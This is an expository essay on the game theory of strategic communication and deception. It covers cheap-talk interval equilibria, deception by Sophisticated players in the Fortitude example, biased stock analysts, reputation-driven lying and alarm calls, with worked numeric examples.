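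She, in turn, knows that Believers outnumber Inverters, so she chooses a message that will fool Believers. She could announce Normandy and attack Calais, as the Liars do. That would win 1.4 from each Believer and nothing from anyone else, for an average of 0.63. Announcing Calais and attacking Normandy wins only 1 from each Believer, but it also wins 1 from each Sophisticated receiver, and she averages 0.85.

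### Why the game is no longer zero-sum

Each encounter in this population is still zero-sum, because one side loses what the other gains. But the interests of two Sophisticated players can partly agree when they plan their strategies, because each has to consider the Mortals they might meet instead.

Suppose 70 percent of receivers are Believers, 10 percent are Inverters and 20 percent are Sophisticated. The sender now earns 0.98 by announcing Normandy and attacking Calais, and 0.90 by doing the reverse. Sophisticated receivers also prefer that she attack Calais, because they are defending it and lose nothing, whereas they would lose 1 if she attacked Normandy. The sender and the Sophisticated receivers therefore both benefit when she concentrates on the Believers.

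Announcements also stop being cheap talk in this population. Liars and Truthtellers say different things, so a sender's announcement is evidence of her type.

If Inverters outnumber Believers, telling the truth can fool the most people. Crawford finds an example in the Chinese novel *Three Kingdoms*. The defeated general Cao Cao can flee by either an easy main road or the awful Huarong Road. His pursuer Kongming waits in ambush on the Huarong Road and lights campfires there. Cao Cao assumes the fires are meant to scare him off an unguarded route, so he takes the Huarong Road and is caught. Kongming deceived him with an accurate signal, much as a Sophisticated sender facing mostly Inverters would announce Normandy and then attack it.

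### When credulous players are safe

All this holds only if there are few enough Sophisticated players. Suppose instead that they make up 70 percent of each role, with 20 percent Liars and 10 percent Truthtellers among the senders, and 20 percent Believers and 10 percent Inverters among the receivers. The Sophisticated senders then mix their announcements and targets so that 42 percent of attacks fall on Calais and 58 percent on Normandy, whichever place the sender announced. A receiver who leaves Calais open now loses 0.42 × 1.4, or 0.58, on average, and one who leaves Normandy open loses 0.58 × 1. These losses are equal, so a Believer does no worse than any other receiver.

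Sophisticated receivers do the same for Mortal senders. They mix their defences so that both targets are worth 0.58 after either announcement, so Liars and Truthtellers earn as much as everyone else. These payoffs are the same as in the ordinary equilibrium, where announcements mean nothing.

Sophisticated players maintain this balance out of self-interest. If Calais were attacked more than 42 percent of the time after some announcement, Sophisticated receivers would defend Calais and Sophisticated senders would switch to Normandy. But the balance requires enough Sophisticated players. Mortal senders all attack Calais, so with these payoffs at least 58 percent of senders must be Sophisticated. Believers and Inverters can each make up at most 42 percent of receivers; otherwise, Sophisticated receivers could not even out the defences.

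### How well does this explain Fortitude?

Crawford wants to explain both why the Germans fell for an enemy's cheap props and why the Allies settled for Normandy. In his model, a Sophisticated German commander defends Calais because he would rather risk a surprise at Normandy than leave Calais open to an ordinary attacker, who would attack Calais whether she lied or told the truth. A Sophisticated Allied commander attacks Normandy because both Believers and Sophisticated German commanders will be defending Calais. Neither commander chooses at random, unlike Hendricks and McAfee's attacker.

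With Crawford's numbers, this is the equilibrium if fewer than 58 percent of receivers are Believers and fewer than 26 percent of senders are Sophisticated. He considers these ranges plausible but did not measure them. If more than 58 percent of receivers were Believers, the Allies in the model would feint at Normandy and attack Calais. The model therefore explains Fortitude only under an assumption about how credulous commanders were, and we can't test that assumption with one invasion. Crawford says that the actual history was "much more complex".

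The model drops the assumption that everyone plays an equilibrium strategy, and it is the only one of the three explanations in which a free lie earns anything. It is therefore the most relevant to the claim that zero-sum play rewards lying, but also the easiest to undermine, because the profit comes from other people's mistakes. In the table's population, Believers lose 1.04 on average and Sophisticated receivers only 0.20, which gives Believers a strong reason to change. Crawford suggests that if players drift towards whatever does better, the Sophisticated types will spread until all types earn about the same. Some Believers could remain at that point, but a lie would no longer earn more than the truth. The bettor in poker, by contrast, makes her extra quarter of the pot even against a caller who never makes a mistake.

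## How much can be said when interests partly agree?

Sally could tell Rayco everything in the first job game and nothing in the second. Most conflicts of interest fall in between. An applicant who wants the pay of a harder job may want to seem a little more capable than she is, but not so capable that she gets a job she can't handle. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much a sender like this can tell a receiver who reasons as carefully as she does.

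In the simplest version of their model, Sally's ability is a number θ between 0 and 1, and Rayco starts out thinking every value equally likely. Sally sends a message, and Rayco then chooses a number *a* for how demanding her job will be. Each side wants to keep its own loss small:

Rayco's loss = (*a* − θ)²

Sally's loss = (*a* − θ − *b*)²

Rayco wants the job's difficulty to match Sally's ability, while Sally wants a job that is harder than that by *b*, the bias. Both sides know the bias. If it is 0.05 and Sally's ability is 0.40, she would most like a job of difficulty 0.45.

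### Why precise claims unravel

If Rayco took Sally's stated ability at face value, she would add 0.05 to it. If Rayco then subtracted 0.05, she would add 0.10, and so on. Farrell and Rabin argue that Rayco may still be able to believe a less precise claim, because a claim can be meaningful without being precise. If Rayco only ever draws one of a few conclusions about her ability, the smallest exaggeration that would change its conclusion may be too big to tempt her.

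The jobs that Rayco might assign must be at least 2*b* apart. For any two of them, there is an ability *t* at which Sally would be indifferent between them. Her favourite job at that ability, *t* + *b*, is halfway between the two. Only applicants with an ability of *t* or less end up in the lower job, and Rayco sets that job at their average ability, so it can't be above *t*. The lower job is therefore at least *b* below the halfway point, and the higher job is just as far above it.

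### Finding the intervals

More able applicants want harder jobs, so the abilities of the applicants who end up in any one job form an unbroken interval. Rayco learns only which interval contains Sally's ability, and its best choice is the midpoint of that interval.

The intervals can't all be the same width. Suppose Sally could say "low", "medium" or "high", each covering a third of the scale, and Rayco responded with jobs of 0.17, 0.50 and 0.83. If Sally's ability is 0.30, she wants a job of 0.35, which is closer to 0.50 than to 0.17. She would therefore say "medium" even though her ability is in the low interval, as would anyone else with an ability between 0.28 and 0.33. To deter them, the medium interval has to be wider than the low one, so that its midpoint is further above the job they want.

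The exact width comes from the applicant at the boundary, who must be indifferent. Let her ability be *t*, with an interval of width *w* below her and one of width *w′* above. The two jobs are *t* − *w*/2 and *t* + *w′*/2. Her favourite, *t* + *b*, must be equally far from both:

*b* + *w*/2 = *w′*/2 − *b*, which gives *w′* = *w* + 4*b*

Each interval is therefore 4*b* wider than the one below it. Applicants slightly above the boundary prefer the higher job, and those slightly below prefer the lower one. *Feedback Design in the Shadow of Strategic Communication* (2026) includes a short proof that checking neighbouring intervals is enough, because an applicant who doesn't want to move up one interval won't want to move up two.

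With *N* intervals, the widths are *w*, *w* + 4*b*, *w* + 8*b* and so on, and they must fill the whole scale:

*Nw* + 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* = 1

With *N* intervals, the first has a positive width only if 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is less than 1. At a bias of 0.05, that expression is 0.6 for three intervals and 1.2 for four, so Sally can use three at most. The narrowest of the three is 0.4/3, or about 0.133, wide.

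| Sally's ability | Width of interval | Job Rayco assigns |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.133 | 0.133 | 0.067 |
| 0.133 to 0.467 | 0.333 | 0.300 |
| 0.467 to 1 | 0.533 | 0.733 |

If Sally said nothing, Rayco would assign a job of 0.5 and its expected loss would be 1/12, or about 0.083. An interval of width *w* contributes *w*³/12 to that loss, so Sally's three vague statements, one for each interval, reduce it by about four fifths, to about 0.016.

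### Which equilibrium to expect

The same bias also allows the usual babbling equilibrium and an equilibrium with two intervals, divided at 0.4, in which Rayco's expected loss is 0.023. Crawford and Sobel proved that such equilibria exist under much more general assumptions. Their theorem was correct, but the proof contained errors, which Kono and Kandori (2021) repaired in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*.

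Before Sally learns her ability, she and Rayco both prefer the equilibrium with the most intervals. Rayco's jobs match her ability on average, so her expected loss exceeds Rayco's by *b*² in every equilibrium. Once she knows her ability, she may prefer an equilibrium with fewer intervals. With an ability of 0.50, she wants a job of 0.55. Three intervals give her 0.73, and babbling would have given her 0.50, which is closer to what she wants.

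Sobel takes one reason to expect the finest equilibrium from his work with Chen and Kartik. Suppose Sally could always say "I have no ability at all", a sentence nobody normally uses, and have Rayco believe her. If she really had no ability, she would want a job of 0.05, and the sentence would get her 0. That is closer to what she wants than the 0.50 she gets in the babbling equilibrium or the 0.20 she gets with two intervals, so she would use the sentence and upset either equilibrium. With three intervals she gets 0.067, which is closer still, so she has no reason to use it. *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money* selects the same equilibrium by letting the sender throw away a little money as she speaks. With a strong restriction on what the receiver may infer from unexpected behaviour, the remaining equilibria approach the most informative one as the amount of money shrinks to zero.

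Farrell and Rabin nonetheless warn against assuming that people will always say as much as their incentives allow. In one of their examples, Sally knows which of two tasks is worth doing. Rayco can hire her for a particular task or as a better-paid manager who picks the task herself. In one equilibrium, she reveals the right task before Rayco hires her and so loses the better job. But this equilibrium requires Rayco to take every possible reply, even a refusal to answer, as naming one task or the other, and Farrell and Rabin think Sally would refuse to answer.

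### What a small conflict costs

The table shows the most informative equilibrium at several levels of bias.

| Bias | Number of intervals | Narrowest | Widest | Rayco's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.02 | 0.26 | 0.003 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.016 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.031 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.061 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.083 |

*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) uses the model to test language models as senders. It gives the largest number of intervals as −½ + ½√(1 + 2/*b*), rounded up.

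Once the bias reaches 1/4, the lower of two intervals would have no width, so Sally can't tell Rayco anything, even though they still agree that abler applicants should have harder jobs.

Even small conflicts of interest cause surprisingly large losses. At a bias of 0.01, the top message covers more than a quarter of the scale. Rayco's loss is roughly a third of the bias throughout the table. If it let Sally choose her own job, its loss would be only *b*², which is 0.0001 at a bias of 0.01 and 0.0025 at a bias of 0.05. Sally also does worse than she would if she could commit to telling the whole truth. At a bias of 0.05, her expected loss is 0.018 instead of 0.0025. Sobel observes that in this sense the ability to lie hurts both players.

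These limits apply to a single conversation. Kivinen and Kuzmics show that if two very patient players meet repeatedly, the receiver's average loss can stay below 0.017 however large the bias is.

Crawford and Sobel also found that, under some assumptions, communication improves as the players' preferences move closer together. Dilmé (2022), in *Strategic Communication with a Small Conflict of Interest*, shows that when the conflict is small, this holds if the bias shrinks evenly across all states but can fail if it shrinks in only some. Intervals widen up the scale where the sender wants to overstate the facts and narrow where she wants to understate them. If she loses the urge to understate, the intervals higher up may be wider than before. In Dilmé's example, replacing a central banker with one who is just as tough on high inflation but more lenient on low inflation can worsen communication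 with the private sector and leave everyone worse off.

### Vague but true

In the three-interval equilibrium, Sally can truthfully say "my ability is between 0.13 and 0.47." Sobel shows that every equilibrium outcome in this model can arise from a sender who never lies, although she never tells the whole truth. Every outcome can also arise without deception. If Sally made either of the other two statements, Rayco would rule out her true ability, so the statement she does make brings Rayco as close to the truth as any message can.

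A true statement can still harm the receiver. If Sally's ability is 0.15 and she truthfully says that she is in the middle interval, Rayco gives her a job of 0.30. If she had falsely claimed to be in the lowest interval, Rayco would have given her a job of 0.07, which is closer to her ability. The same is true of every applicant whose ability is less than 0.05 above a boundary, which is a tenth of all applicants. Rayco knows this, but it can prevent the harm only by ignoring what Sally says, which would leave it much worse off.

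The model doesn't predict that senders will be truthful, because the same outcomes can arise from any code that Rayco understands. Sobel also describes a result from his work with Kartik. They assumed that abler applicants never make lower claims and that higher claims never lead to easier jobs. After they ruled out strategies that no sensible player would use, all applicants exaggerated, making only the few highest claims available. Rayco discounted what they said and lost nothing by it.

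Sally cannot gain by lying in this model because, whatever her ability, her equilibrium message already gets her the job she likes best of the three. So a partial conflict between two players who know each other's interests makes talk vague, but does not by itself make lying profitable. Lying becomes profitable only when some other condition is added, such as a receiver who can't tell friends from rivals.

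Sobel finds some deception at the very bottom of the scale. If Rayco would believe the unused sentence "I have no ability at all", a Sally with no ability deceives Rayco by saying only that she is in the lowest interval. She gets a job of 0.067 instead of 0, which she slightly prefers.

### Common interest in random games

In this model, the sender's bias is the same at every ability. *Communication and Common Interest* (Godfrey-Smith and Martínez, 2013) examines whether common interest also predicts communication in games without such a regular structure. A computer chose the payoffs at random from the whole numbers 0 to 99. Each game had three equally likely states, three messages and three acts for the receiver.

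Their measure of common interest, *C*, is the share of pairs of acts that both players rank the same way. Three acts make three pairs in each of the three states, or nine in all, so *C* has ten possible values from 0 to 1. By the same method, Sally's first job game would score 1, her second 0.5, and Rayco's game with Nora 0.

They generated 1,500 games at each level and searched them for equilibria in which the receiver's acts carried some information about the state. At zero common interest, only a small number of games had one. The share rose with each level but stayed below 100 percent even at full common interest. In about one game in nine at that level, the same act is best in every state, so the receiver has no use for advice. The search can miss equilibria, so the true shares may be somewhat higher.

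An equilibrium can exist without players ever finding it. Martínez and Godfrey-Smith (2015), in *Common Interest and Signaling Games*, therefore simulated populations of senders and receivers, each with 27 possible fixed strategies. A strategy became more common if it earned more than its population's average and less common if it earned less. They ran 1,500 games at each level of common interest, starting each game from 1,000 random mixtures of strategies, for 15 million runs in total.

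The share of runs in which communication evolved also rose steadily with *C*. Across the ten levels of *C*, this share correlated at 0.999 with the share of games in the earlier study that had an informative equilibrium. At full common interest, communication never evolved in 165 of the 1,500 games, and in each of these a single act was best in all three states.

This broadly supports Crawford and Sobel's conclusion, but their model predicts how much a sender can say at a given bias, while the random games show how often she can say anything useful. The level of common interest does not reliably indicate how much information passes. Godfrey-Smith and Martínez found games with high common interest in which very little passed, and games with almost no common interest in which a good deal did.

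### Why zero common interest is not zero-sum

Some games with a score of zero still have informative equilibria, even though the players rank the acts in opposite orders in every state. Godfrey-Smith and Martínez constructed the following example, with the sender's payoffs listed first.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act X | 1, 8 | 8, 1 | 0, 6 |
| Act Y | 3, 7 | 6, 3 | 1, 5 |
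| Act Z | 8, 1 | 1, 8 | 5, 3 |

Let the two messages be "red" and "blue". In equilibrium, the sender says "red" in state 1 and "blue" in state 3. In state 2, she says "red" with probability 4/7 and "blue" otherwise. The receiver answers "red" with Y, and he answers "blue" with X with probability 5/7 and Z otherwise.

In state 1 the receiver would prefer X, which is worth 8 to him. But "red" might also mean state 2, where X is worth only 1, so he chooses Y. The sender averages 3.48 and the receiver 5.05. Without messages, the receiver could average only 5, from either X or Y, and the sender at most 3.33.

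Both players gain, which can't happen in a zero-sum game. As in the earlier choice between two doors and a settlement, the players' rankings are opposed but their payoffs don't sum to a constant. In state 1, the payoffs total 10 for Y and 9 for each of the other two acts. Every zero-sum or constant-sum game scores zero on *C*, but many games that score zero are neither. Godfrey-Smith and Martínez don't claim that informative equilibria exist in constant-sum games.

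Communication of this kind is also fragile. The sender could say "blue" every time and be no worse off, and then her message would carry no information. In Martínez and Godfrey-Smith's simulations, communication survived in at most about 2 percent of the runs with zero common interest, and none of those runs settled into an informative equilibrium. Instead, the two populations mostly kept adapting to each other. When messages became informative, receivers began to exploit them, senders changed what they said, and receivers adapted again.

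Senders and receivers kept adapting to each other, in a regular cycle in some games and in what looked like chaos in others. In the chaotic-looking games, senders at times revealed the state perfectly, and receivers used it against them. When the simulations let strategies mutate into one another, communication at zero common interest disappeared.

### Senders who always want the same thing

In the second job game, Sally's wishes didn't depend on her ability, and she could say nothing useful. *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives* (Lipnowski and Ravid, 2020) shows that a sender with fixed wishes can do better when the receiver has more choices.

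In their example, a think tank advises a lawmaker who can pass reform 1, pass reform 2 or keep the status quo. One reform is good and the other is bad, and the lawmaker thinks each is equally likely to be the good one. He will pass a reform only if he is at least 75 percent sure it is good, and at exactly 75 percent he is indifferent between passing it and keeping the status quo. The think tank knows which reform is good, but its payoff depends only on what passes: 2 for reform 2, 1 for reform 1 and 0 for neither.

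If the lawmaker believed every recommendation, the think tank would always recommend reform 2. Suppose instead that it recommends reform 2 whenever reform 2 is the good one, and also a third of the time when it isn't. A recommendation of reform 2 is then right 75 percent of the time, and the lawmaker can pass it half the time and keep the status quo otherwise. The think tank gets an average of 1 from this recommendation. A recommendation of reform 1 is always right, so the lawmaker always passes it, and the think tank again gets 1. It therefore has no reason to prefer either message, and it does better than the 0 it would get by staying silent.

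The think tank becomes credible by making its favourite recommendation less reliable. Lipnowski and Ravid prove more generally that a sender whose wishes don't depend on the facts can gain from talking only if some way of informing the receiver would leave the sender better off than silence would, whatever the receiver learned. The think tank meets this condition because complete honesty would guarantee it a payoff of at least 1. Sally doesn't, because any news that lowered Rayco's opinion of her would leave her in the undemanding job, which she would also get by staying silent.

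The test also explains why some sales advice is credible. A seller who wants a sale but doesn't care which product he sells can credibly tell a buyer which one suits her best. A broker who earns a fee on every trade can credibly tell an investor whether to hold more or less of an asset, because she profits whether the investor buys or sells.

Unlike Sally's vague statements, the think tank's advice deceives. When reform 1 is the good one and the think tank recommends reform 2, the lawmaker thinks there is only a 25 percent chance that reform 1 is good, whereas a recommendation of reform 1 would have made him certain. He then passes the bad reform half the time. But the think tank gets an average of 1 from either message, so it gains nothing by misleading him. It also gains nothing by being honest, which *Robust Communication* (2025) emphasises about equilibria of this type. Its own payoffs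 give it no reason to mislead him exactly a third of the time, and if it did so more often, the lawmaker would stop passing reform 2.

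## When does partial agreement make lying profitable?

Sally and the think tank gained nothing by misleading listeners who knew the speaker's motives. Lying becomes profitable when the receiver can't tell an enemy from a friend, as when Rayco mistook a rival's message for a friend's. Because friends are honest, the receiver has good reason to believe what he hears, and an enemy can exploit that trust.

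### A friend or an enemy

The following illustrative model uses invented payoffs. A traveller reaches a fork where only one road leads to town, and he thinks left and right equally likely. He gets 1 if he reaches town and 0 if he doesn't. He can ask a stranger, who knows the way. With probability *p* she is a friend, who also gets 1 if he reaches town. Otherwise she is an enemy, who gets 1 if he doesn't. He knows *p*, but friends and enemies look the same.

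If he follows directions, he will be right with probability *p*, because friends will tell the truth and enemies will lie. He would be right half the time by guessing, so he should follow directions only if *p* is above one half.

When fewer than half of the strangers are friends, no useful information can pass in any equilibrium. If he tended to go the way strangers pointed, friends would point the right way and enemies the wrong way. Because most strangers are enemies, he would do better to go the opposite way. But then friends and enemies would both reverse their directions, and he would again be wrong more often than right. He can only respond in the same way to everything he hears, so enemies gain nothing by lying and friends can't help him.

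He believes what he hears when *p* is above one half. An enemy's lie then cuts his chance of reaching town from the 1/2 he would have by guessing to 0. Since a share 1 − *p* of strangers are enemies, the average harm from lies is (1 − *p*)/2. Friends raise his chance from 1/2 to 1, for an average benefit of *p*/2.

| Share of friends | Traveller's accuracy | Enemy's gain from a lie | Average harm from lies | Average benefit from friends |
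|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.225 | 0.275 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.45 |

The harm is greatest just above the threshold, where it is close to 1/4. With 55 percent friends, the traveller gains only 0.05 by listening, because lies cancel most of what he gains from friends. With 90 percent friends, each lie does just as much damage, but he meets far fewer liars.

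These lies deceive the traveller even though he has made no mistake. Unlike Crawford's Believers, he can't do better by being less trusting, unless he finds a way to tell friends from enemies. A reader replying to the online essay *Comment on "Deception as Cooperation"* calls such deceivers parasitic on the honest senders they resemble. If easy profits attracted more enemies, *p* would fall towards one half, and any further fall would end the profits and leave friends unable to communicate with the traveller too.

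The threshold of one half depends on the stakes chosen here. Suppose the traveller could also wait for a reliable guide, an option worth *s* to him, where *s* is between 1/2 and 1. He would then follow a stranger only if *p* was above *s*. Each lie would reduce his payoff by *s*, and the average harm just above the threshold would be *s*(1 − *s*). If *s* were 0.8, the peak harm would be 0.16, and strangers from a population with 55 percent friends would do him no harm because he would ignore them. Rayco, with its own payoffs, needed more than 75 percent friends. In each of these cases, lies gain nothing until receivers start to listen, do the most total harm just after that, and do less as enemies become rarer. In Werewolf and similar games, a larger group faces the same uncertainty.

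### Advisers who may be biased

A stock analyst's interests are seldom completely opposed to those of investors, but he may want them to overvalue a company. Morgan and Stocken (2003), in *An Analysis of Stock Recommendations*, studied investors who don't know whether an analyst has this motive. They found that any such uncertainty prevents analysts from revealing everything they know. Even analysts who share the investors' interests can never credibly report good news, though they can credibly report bad news under some conditions.

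Suppose a company is worth some amount between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and only the analyst knows the amount. A share *p* of analysts are honest and want investors to value the company correctly. The rest want the highest valuation they can get. Investors value the company at its expected worth, given the analyst's report.

In one equilibrium, honest analysts state the exact worth of any company below some cutoff *c* and say "buy" for any company above it. Biased analysts want to inflate the price, so they always say "buy". Investors therefore believe every low report. But a "buy" could come from an honest analyst rating a good company or a biased one rating any company, so investors value the company at the average across these cases.

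That average must equal *c*. If it were higher, an honest analyst whose company was worth slightly more than *c* would rather report a value just under *c*, which would be nearer the truth. If it were lower, biased analysts would stop saying "buy" and report values just under *c* instead. Averaging over everyone who says "buy" gives

*c* = (1 − *pc*²) / (2 − 2*pc*), so *c* = 1 / (1 + √(1 − *p*))

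Without reports, investors would value every company at 0.5. The table shows how much more than 0.5 a biased analyst gets by always saying "buy".

| Share of honest analysts | Valuation after "buy" | Biased analyst's gain | Gain averaged over all analysts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.022 |
| 60% | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.045 |
| 90% | 0.76 | 0.26 | 0.026 |
| 99% | 0.91 | 0.41 | 0.004 |

Even when 99 percent of analysts are honest, an analyst who knows that a company is worth 0.95 can't get investors to value it above 0.91. There is no sharp threshold, because investors can adjust a valuation by degrees, whereas the traveller had to choose a road. A liar gains more from a false "buy" when more analysts are honest, but the total distortion is greatest when about 62 percent of them are.

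Morgan and Stocken also found that coarse rating categories, like those brokerages use, can arise in equilibrium. Sobel observes that their model, which mixes biased and unbiased senders, allows more deception than one in which every sender is biased.

Evidence from the stock market fits parts of this account. Wang compared analysts affiliated with a company's underwriter, the bank that sells its shares to the public, with unaffiliated analysts, and found that the two groups' recommendations differed only in the "Strong Buy" category. The theory predicts distortion in good news. Crawford retells the case of Henry Blodget, a Merrill Lynch analyst whose ratings ran from 1 for "buy" to 5 for "sell". Between 1999 and 2001, Blodget never rated an internet stock 4 or 5. He publicly kept his favourable rating of one company, LifeMinders, as its share price fell from $22.69 to between $3 and $5,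 while disparaging it in private emails to colleagues.

Not all investors behave like those in the model. In *Are Investors Naive About Incentives?*, Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2004) found from New York Stock Exchange trading records that large traders, mostly institutions, showed no unusual reaction to "buy" recommendations and sold when an analyst said "hold". Small traders didn't allow for the upward bias in ratings. Some of the profit from inflated ratings therefore seems to come from credulity, which better reasoning could remove, as well as from doubt about who is biased.

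### Truth as an investment

An enemy who expects to meet the receiver again may do better by telling the truth for a while. In *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985), people whose motives are uncertain become credible by consistently providing accurate and valuable information. An enemy can build credibility this way and later use it to deceive the receiver, and the theory describes when the enemy gains by doing so.

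Suppose the traveller meets the same stranger at two forks, the first worth 1 and the second worth 5. After the first fork, he learns which road was right. Friends always tell the truth, so a single lie exposes an enemy, and he ignores her from then on. Ignoring her is the worst he can do to her here, though repeated games also allow stronger punishments.

Suppose 90 percent of strangers are friends, the first fork is worth 1, and the second is worth 5. If an enemy lies at the first fork, she wins 1, but the listener then ignores her and guesses at the second. That gives her another 2.5 on average, for a total of 3.5. If she tells the truth at the first fork, she wins nothing there, but he believes her at the second, so she can lie and win 5. She therefore does better by saving her lie for the second fork. In general, she waits if the second fork is worth more than twice the first.

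The traveller learns nothing about her from her good behaviour at the first fork, because friends and enemies act alike there. He still thinks, correctly, that there is a 10 percent chance that she is an enemy. A clean record on small matters is no evidence about a large one if an enemy would have kept the same record. But he benefits from her patience, since he always takes the right road at the first fork.

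Repetition also makes lying profitable where a single conversation would not. Suppose only 40 percent of strangers are friends, so that in the single-fork model he would listen to nobody. With two forks, there is an equilibrium in which enemies tell the truth at the first fork two thirds of the time. The directions he gets there are right with probability

0.4 + 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.8

so he follows them. Half of the strangers who pass this test are friends, which leaves him indifferent at the second fork, and he follows their directions there with probability 0.4.

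An enemy who lies straight away gets 1 + 2.5 = 3.5. One who waits gets 5 × (0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5), which is also 3.5, so she is willing to do either. If nobody talked, she would get 3. The traveller gains too, averaging 3.3 instead of 3, because enemies must sometimes help him in order to pass for friends. Friends also gain when he reaches town more often with their help.

In this example a single lie proves the stranger is dishonest, because the stranger knows the way for certain. In *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets*, Benabou and Laroque (1992) extended Sobel's theory to people with noisy private information, such as company insiders and market gurus. Even an honest forecaster is then sometimes wrong, so a false forecast doesn't prove dishonesty. They found that opportunists can manipulate prices repeatedly without ever being fully found out.

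Suppose an honest forecaster is right 75 percent of the time, while a dishonest one has equally good information but always predicts the opposite of what it suggests. Investors start out 80 percent sure that a forecaster is honest. One wrong forecast lowers that to 57 percent and a second lowers it to 31 percent, so a dishonest forecaster can mislead them twice before they stop listening. If her information is wrong, her intended lie turns out to be true, which at the start would raise investors' confidence in her from 80 to 92 percent.

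A dishonest adviser has the most reason to protect her reputation when it is in the middle range. At either extreme, one more report would barely change what the listener thinks of her. *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) gives an example in which the adviser cares ten times as much about the later decision as about the current one. She still lies most of the time if her reputation is very high or very low, but she tells the truth more often in between.

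### When a friend misreports

The same concern for reputation can make a well-meaning adviser lie. Morris's opening example is a social scientist who isn't racist but has concluded that affirmative action is a poor way to deal with racism. The policy maker she advises shares her aims, but he knows that a racist would also oppose the policy. If she says what she thinks, he will trust her less on other questions. She may therefore recommend the policy just so that he will listen to her later, when her advice could do more good.

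In Morris's model, an adviser receives a signal about the state of the world that is usually right. In one interpretation, she advises an investor on how much to put into a risky asset. A good adviser wants what the investor wants, while a bad one always wants him to invest more, perhaps because she has surplus stock to sell. After each piece of advice, the investor sees how the asset did and revises his opinion of the adviser.

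Suppose signals are right 75 percent of the time, the investor thinks good and bad advisers equally likely, and bad advisers always say "buy". If good advisers are honest, the investor's belief that his adviser is good moves from 50 percent to the following:

| Advice | Asset does well | Asset does badly |
|---|---|---|
| "Buy" | 43% | 20% |
| "Don't buy" | 100% | 100% |

Bad advisers say "buy" more often than good ones do, so a good adviser who says "buy" hurts her reputation even if she turns out to be right. Saying "don't buy" improves her reputation even if she is wrong. So when her signal is favourable, she has to weigh her reputation against getting the current decision right.

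In this example the adviser has only a weak temptation to lie. The investor invests an amount equal to his estimate of the probability that the asset will do well, and his loss is the square of his error. He invests 0.58 after "buy" and 0.25 after "don't buy". A good adviser with a favourable signal thinks the right amount is 0.75, so she expects a false "don't buy" to increase his loss. She gains from the lie only if the later decision matters about twelve times as much as this one.

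Morris proves that if the later decision matters enough, the investor learns nothing about the asset or the adviser from the first conversation. As good advisers say "don't buy" more often, saying "buy" damages an adviser's reputation more. The investor also learns less from "don't buy", so saying it falsely does less immediate harm. Bad advisers then have less reason to say "buy", since it hurts their reputation more and persuades the investor less. If the investor had paid less attention to the adviser's motives, a good adviser could have told him the truth.

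This result depends on what a bad adviser wants. The enemies in Sobel's theory and in Benabou and Laroque's want the receiver to make the wrong decision, whatever the right one is. A truthful report doesn't make a friend look like such an enemy, so she can stay honest. Morris's bad adviser has a bias whose direction everyone knows, so a truthful report in that direction can make a good adviser look bad. The result also depends on noise in the advisers' information. If advisers were always perfectly informed, the investor could treat any false report as proof of a bad adviser, and enough concern for the future could keep both kinds honest.

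Reputation can also help the investor in the model. It can make bad advisers offer less biased advice, and it helps him learn which kind of adviser he has. If the current decision matters more than the later one, there is an equilibrium in which good advisers tell the truth, and he gets both benefits with no drawback. Chen and Ishida (2015), in *Careerist experts and political incorrectness*, describe circumstances in which unbiased experts protect their reputations by deliberately taking the politically incorrect side, so experts don't always lie in the direction Morris describes.

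In *Biased Recommendations from Biased and Unbiased Experts*, Chung and Harbaugh tested a related prediction in the laboratory. An expert recommended one of two actions, much like a salesperson recommending one of two products, and earned nothing if the decision maker chose neither. In some treatments, the decision maker didn't know whether the expert earned more from one action than from the other. Experts who earned more from one action lied more in these treatments than when their bias was known. Experts with equal incentives tended to push the action that a biased expert wouldn't favor, as the theory predicts, because recommending it looked less suspicious. Decision makers didn't seem to discount those recommendations enough.

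This supports Morris's mechanism, but the match isn't exact. Chung and Harbaugh's unbiased experts still wanted to make a sale, so they didn't fully share the decision maker's interests, and they were trying to avoid an immediate refusal rather than a future loss of reputation. Their results also differ from those of an earlier experiment by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, in which experts lied less when their biases were undisclosed. Disclosure may have made those experts feel freer to exaggerate. Removing doubt about a sender's motives makes it harder to pass off a lie as honest advice, but it doesn't reliably make people more honest.

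### How much deception can signalling bear?

The traveller at a single fork found all directions useless when there were too many enemies. Martínez (2015), in *Deception in Sender–Receiver Games*, describes the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith as holding a view that associates deception with the existence of signals that undermine communication in this way. Martínez replies with games in which deceptive signals can be arbitrarily frequent and information still gets from sender to receiver.

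A made-up example, not one of Martínez's games, shows how that is possible. Two animals forage together, and one of them keeps watch. A predator is nearby on 1 day in 100, and staying put on such a day lowers the other animal's payoff by 1,000. Running away lowers it by 1 on any day. Without warnings, the other animal should run every day, since staying would lower its payoff by 10 on average.

The lookout always gives the alarm when there is a predator. On 90 percent of safe days she has found food, and she gives a false alarm so that she can eat alone. On the other safe days she keeps quiet because she prefers company. Over 1,000 days, she gives about 10 true alarms and 891 false ones, and keeps quiet on 99 days.

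The other animal should run from every alarm, even though almost 99 percent are false. With a 1.1 percent chance of a predator, it would lose about 11 on average by staying. It also gains from having a lookout, because it can stay and eat on the 99 quiet days. If the lookout found food on 99 percent of safe days, false alarms would be even more common and the benefit would be smaller but still positive.

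The false alarms are deceptive by Sobel's definition, because the other animal would have known it was safe if the lookout had stayed silent. They also make the alarm nearly uninformative, since hearing it raises the estimated chance of a predator only from 1 to 1.1 percent. Communication still works because silence is completely reliable. Deception can therefore be very common without destroying a signalling system, as long as some message still separates cases that call for different actions. If the lookout gave the alarm every day, her signals would carry no information. The traveller had no similarly reliable message, because every enemy wanted him to take the wrong road.

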